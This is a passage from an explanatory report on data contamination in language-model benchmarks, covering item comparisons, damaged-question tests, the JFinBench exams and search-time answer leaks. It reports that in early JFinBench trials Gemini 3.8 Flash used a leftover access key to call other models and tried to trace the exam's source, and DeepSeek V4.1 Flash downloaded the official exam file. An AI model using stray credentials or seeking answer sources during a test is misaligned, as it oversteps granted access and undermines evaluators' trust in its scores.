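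A score gap between two different exams is hard to attribute to earlier exposure. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates* compared models' scores on MMLU's 100 computer security questions with their scores on two sets of 100 Cisco questions. Qwen2, Mistral Large 2 and especially Phi-3 did much worse on the Cisco questions. Keppler, Kunz and colleagues, who later built CyberCertBench, took this as a sign that these models may have trained on MMLU. However, some Cisco questions have several correct answers, and models lost marks when they ignored the instruction to choose two. The Cisco questions also came from ExamTopics, so they may have been in the training data too.

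### Comparing published items with newly written ones

Writing new test items removes any doubt about whether they were available before the models were trained, as long as the items stay private until the models have answered. The new items must still be as hard as the published ones.

Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, took 50 questions from a 2022 board review book and wrote 50 new ones. Five models each answered all 100 in English and Turkish, giving 1,000 answers. They correctly answered 98.4% of the published questions and 97.0% of the new ones.

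The team tested whether the two results were equivalent, which is stricter than testing whether they differ significantly. Before collecting data, it decided that a difference of less than 5 points would be negligible. The 90% confidence interval for the new items' score minus the published items' score ran from −4.1 to +1.3 points. Because the whole interval lay within the 5-point margin, the team declared the results equivalent and called this evidence against strong contamination.

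That evidence is weak because the scores were so close to the maximum. The models scored 97.0% on the new items, so even a perfect score on the published ones would have produced a gap of only 3 percentage points, well inside the margin. The models made almost twice as many errors on the new items (15) as on the published ones (8), although one item in each group accounts for five of that group's errors. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues acknowledge that the margin is wide compared with the overall error rate of 2.3%, and that equal accuracy doesn't exclude contamination.

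The study shows that these models could answer such questions without having seen them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got every new item right. But it is still unclear whether the models had also seen the published items, since they would probably have done well on those either way.

The team found another possible sign of common training data. Five items received two or more wrong answers, and on each item the wrong answers were all the same option. One was a published item asking for the smallest human chromosome, where all five wrong answers were chromosome 22, the traditional textbook answer, instead of 21. But the other four items were newly written, so the models can't have learned those mistakes from leaked copies. The agreement also isn't always between different models, since the published counts imply that on at least one of the five items, the same model gave both wrong answers, one in each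 language.

### Comparing open and withheld halves

Splitting a benchmark at random into an open and a withheld half, as MMLU-CF does, should make the two halves equally hard. If a model later scores higher on the open half, that suggests it was trained on those questions, but similar scores don't rule this out.

The comparison also misses leaks from before the split. If both halves were already on a dump site, a model may have memorized both, and its scores on them will match. The table above applies here too, so with 300 items in each half, the test will often miss a 5-point advantage.

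### Giving the model damaged questions

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* proposes a test that needs no second set of items. One copy of the model, the "router", passes a question to another copy, the "worker", which sees only the router's text and picks an option. In the control condition, one router passes on the whole question. In the noisy condition, one to nine routers each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions together.

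Damaged questions should never be easier than the originals, so if the worker does better on them, fragments from several routers may have combined to cause it to recall the benchmark.

The team tested 12 models this way on 100 questions from a public multiple-choice benchmark. Five models beat their control score with one noisy router, and ten models did with eight noisy routers. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its control score at all nine settings, by 1 to 7 points.

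There are reasons to doubt that this measures contamination. Across the published results, models beat the control in 62 of 108 comparisons, and by a single question in 15 of those. Each model's nine comparisons also share one control run, so a control score that is slightly low by chance can make all nine look suspicious.

Some runs also seem to have failed for technical reasons. Qwen3.5-122B scored 39% in the control condition, 0% with three to seven noisy routers, and 54% with eight. Random guessing would have scored above zero, so the worker was probably not returning usable answers in the middle settings. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest gain, 26 points, but its control score was only 16% and it also scored zero at three settings. At nine routers, these two models account for more than half of the net improvement across all 12 models.

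A few gains are too large to be chance. With six noisy routers, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 21 of its earlier mistakes and got only 4 previously correct answers wrong. But these gains may not come from memory, because nine rewordings can make a question clearer and a router that has solved it may hint at the answer. The study included no questions known to be new to the models. Running the same procedure on newly written questions would show whether damaged versions also help when the models cannot have memorized the originals.

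### JFinBench and exams later than every reported cutoff

Benchmark makers can also try to avoid exposure by using exams newer than the models. JFinBench, one of the most thorough examples, takes its 321 separately graded items from 267 problems in six exams held between May and August 2026.

Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed images of the exam pages, and software compared each transcript with the text in the official file to find missing or invented characters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote a separate conversion program for each exam. During the 12 hours of checking described earlier, the author reported problems in plain language and the agent fixed them. The problems included question conditions that a program had mistaken for answer options, page-break notes in the middle of a question, and missing diagrams.

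The items come in four types, each with its own scoring:

- For 193 multiple-choice items, a program extracts the chosen option, and a model judge steps in if the answer is malformed.
- For 87 short answers, the judge accepts equivalent terms and amounts, but every blank must be right.
- For 18 answer forms, with up to about 40 blanks each, the score is the share of blanks filled in correctly.
- For 23 essays, the score is the share of the model answer's key points that the response covers.

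The judge was GPT-5.1. When the team regraded one run with Claude Opus 5.5, no model's overall score changed by more than 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same. The essay rules are generous, since an incorrect statement loses no points unless it contradicts a key point.

Each exam counts equally toward the overall score, so one item in the smallest exam has almost four times the weight of one in the largest. The table gives the average of three runs without tools or web access.

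| Exam | Held in 2026 | Items | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Included in the download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant, short-answer | May 24 | 93 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 84.2% | questions and answers |
| Tax accountant | August 4–6 | 40 | 79.4% | 73.7% | 48.1% | questions |
| Financial planner | May 24 | 65 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.7% | questions, some answers |
| Bank counter services | May | 66 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 90.9% | questions and answers |
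| Nissho bookkeeping | June 14 | 24 | 100.0% | 96.9% | 96.8% | neither |
| Zensho bookkeeping | June 28 | 33 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.9% | neither |
| Overall | | 321 | 95.8% | 93.6% | 83.4% | |

The last column depends on the license for each source. Where the team could not redistribute the text, it supplies a "recipe", a program that rebuilds the items from files the user gets from the publisher. The recipes contain no exam text, and the team warns that they don't give permission to use it. For the tax accountant and Nissho exams, the answers come from TAC, a preparatory school, rather than from the examiners, so some of the errors on the tax exam could be TAC's.

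Developers report cutoffs for only three of the 12 models: January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, March for Gemini 3.8 Flash and April 30 for GPT-6 Astra. All three dates are before the first exam. The other nine models are open-weight and have no reported cutoff. Moonshot released one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, after all six exams.

A release date is better evidence than a reported cutoff, because a developer can't have trained a model on an exam that took place after the model came out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, so unless the company later updated the model, its training data can't have included the August tax exam. Claude Fable 5 still had the highest score on that exam. Kimi K2.6, released in April, is the only one of the 12 models that came out before all the exams. It scored 59.1%, far below Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the newer model is also much larger, so the gap is not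 evidence of a leak.

One accounting question provides a different kind of evidence. Its answer depends on rules that the government amended in March 2026. Without web access, Claude Fable 5 failed it in all three runs, twice choosing the option that fitted the old rules. A model that had memorized the answer key would have chosen the option that fitted the new rules. Benchmark makers could look for more items like this, because an outdated answer suggests that the model learned the subject but not the item.

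Like the results on FormationEval, these scores show that a model can do very well on a test without having seen it. They don't rule out that models saw older questions during training. A model that scores 96% on new questions may also have memorized the 2023 exam, and we can't tell from its score on that exam how much it relied on memory.

### When a new exam contains old questions

A new exam can contain old questions, because examiners reuse them, sometimes changing only the numbers or the names. The US reactor operator exams are an extreme case, with 40 of every 50 questions taken from an existing bank.

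Reusing old items makes an exam look newer than it is, and it also makes leaks harder to detect by comparing scores on old and new exams. Suppose memorization adds 10 points to a model's score on old items, and 40% of the new exam is recycled items that benefit equally. Memorization then adds 4 points to the new exam's score, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If all the items were recycled, there would be no gap.

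During early trials of JFinBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to exploit this possibility. While working on an inheritance tax problem, it queried an older Gemini model about which past or mock exam the problem came from, suggesting that the examiners might have just updated the years. This suggestion was a guess, and the trials are not part of the reported results. The JFinBench paper's discussion of contamination covers training cutoffs but not reused questions. A benchmark maker could search earlier editions for each new item, using the methods for finding near-duplicates, and report scores with and without the reused questions.

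### How items leak after the benchmark is finished

Testing a commercial model sends the questions to its developer, which may be free to train on them. Huang and colleagues typed all 480 pharmacist questions into five public chat products, and Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues entered their unpublished genetics questions into five consumer apps. Leaving out the answer key gives only limited protection, because the conversation also contains the model's own answer, which is usually right if the model is strong.

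An agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs, can send the items to additional companies. In the early JFinBench trials, the team had accidentally left a working access key for a model-hosting service in the test environment, and an image needed for the inheritance tax problem was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the key and made 59 calls to other models, some of which included the text of the problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash downloaded the official exam file and sent pages of it to Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the diagrams. The team hadn't told the models not to do this. Sugiura and colleagues recommend keeping unnecessary keys out of the environment.

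Test questions also become public through research papers. The genetics paper's supplement contains all 100 questions with their answers, so other researchers can check them but can't assume that later models haven't seen them. Keppler and colleagues put their Cisco datasets online and printed five of the questions with answers in an appendix.

### Finding the answer by searching the web

A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if none were in its training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It occurs when a search returns a page that has both the question, or a near-duplicate, and its answer. The team reported that search agents found the dataset with its answers on the hosting site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions across three popular benchmarks. Accuracy on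 those questions fell after the team blocked the site.

Exam questions can be much easier to find. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and used a model to judge whether the pages the agent visited revealed the answer. This happened for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and for 2.7% on MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam.

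The agent got about 95% of the 507 exposed MedMCQA questions right. Its overall score was 87.3%, or 84.9% without those questions. It scored 72.5% without web access, so most of the benefit of searching seems to have come from legitimate information, unless the judge missed many leaks. On another benchmark, the judge found 83% of the leaks that humans had labelled.

Wang and colleagues say that search-time contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. This estimate seems too high. It matches the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its 20.8% on questions where no search returned a link to a site likely to host benchmark material, but those questions may be harder than the rest. The agent saw the answers to only three of the 149 questions, and removing those three lowers the score by about 1.5 points.

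Frequent exposure doesn't always raise scores much. The team also gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 MedQA questions. For 60 of them, it visited a page that had both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web access and 97% without, so searching of any kind added only two points. The 97% could include answers memorized in training, which this comparison can't detect.

New questions and clear rules reduce contamination. Sugiura and colleagues also tested their models with web access and told them not to consult answer keys. They had another model review all 11,556 attempts made with their main agent software. In eight attempts (0.07%), an answer appeared in the search results and matched the agent's final answer. None of the agents had searched for an answer key, but the team scored all eight attempts as zero. The reviewing model saw only the beginning and end of long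 pages, so it could have missed some cases.

Scoring such attempts as zero can lower the score too much, because the model might otherwise have found the answer legitimately. Anthropic used a fairer method in one test of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Anthropic's software flagged 11 unintended solutions, so it blocked the leaked pages and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

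Turning off web access stops a model from looking up answers but doesn't remove what it has already learned. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp's tasks without search tools.
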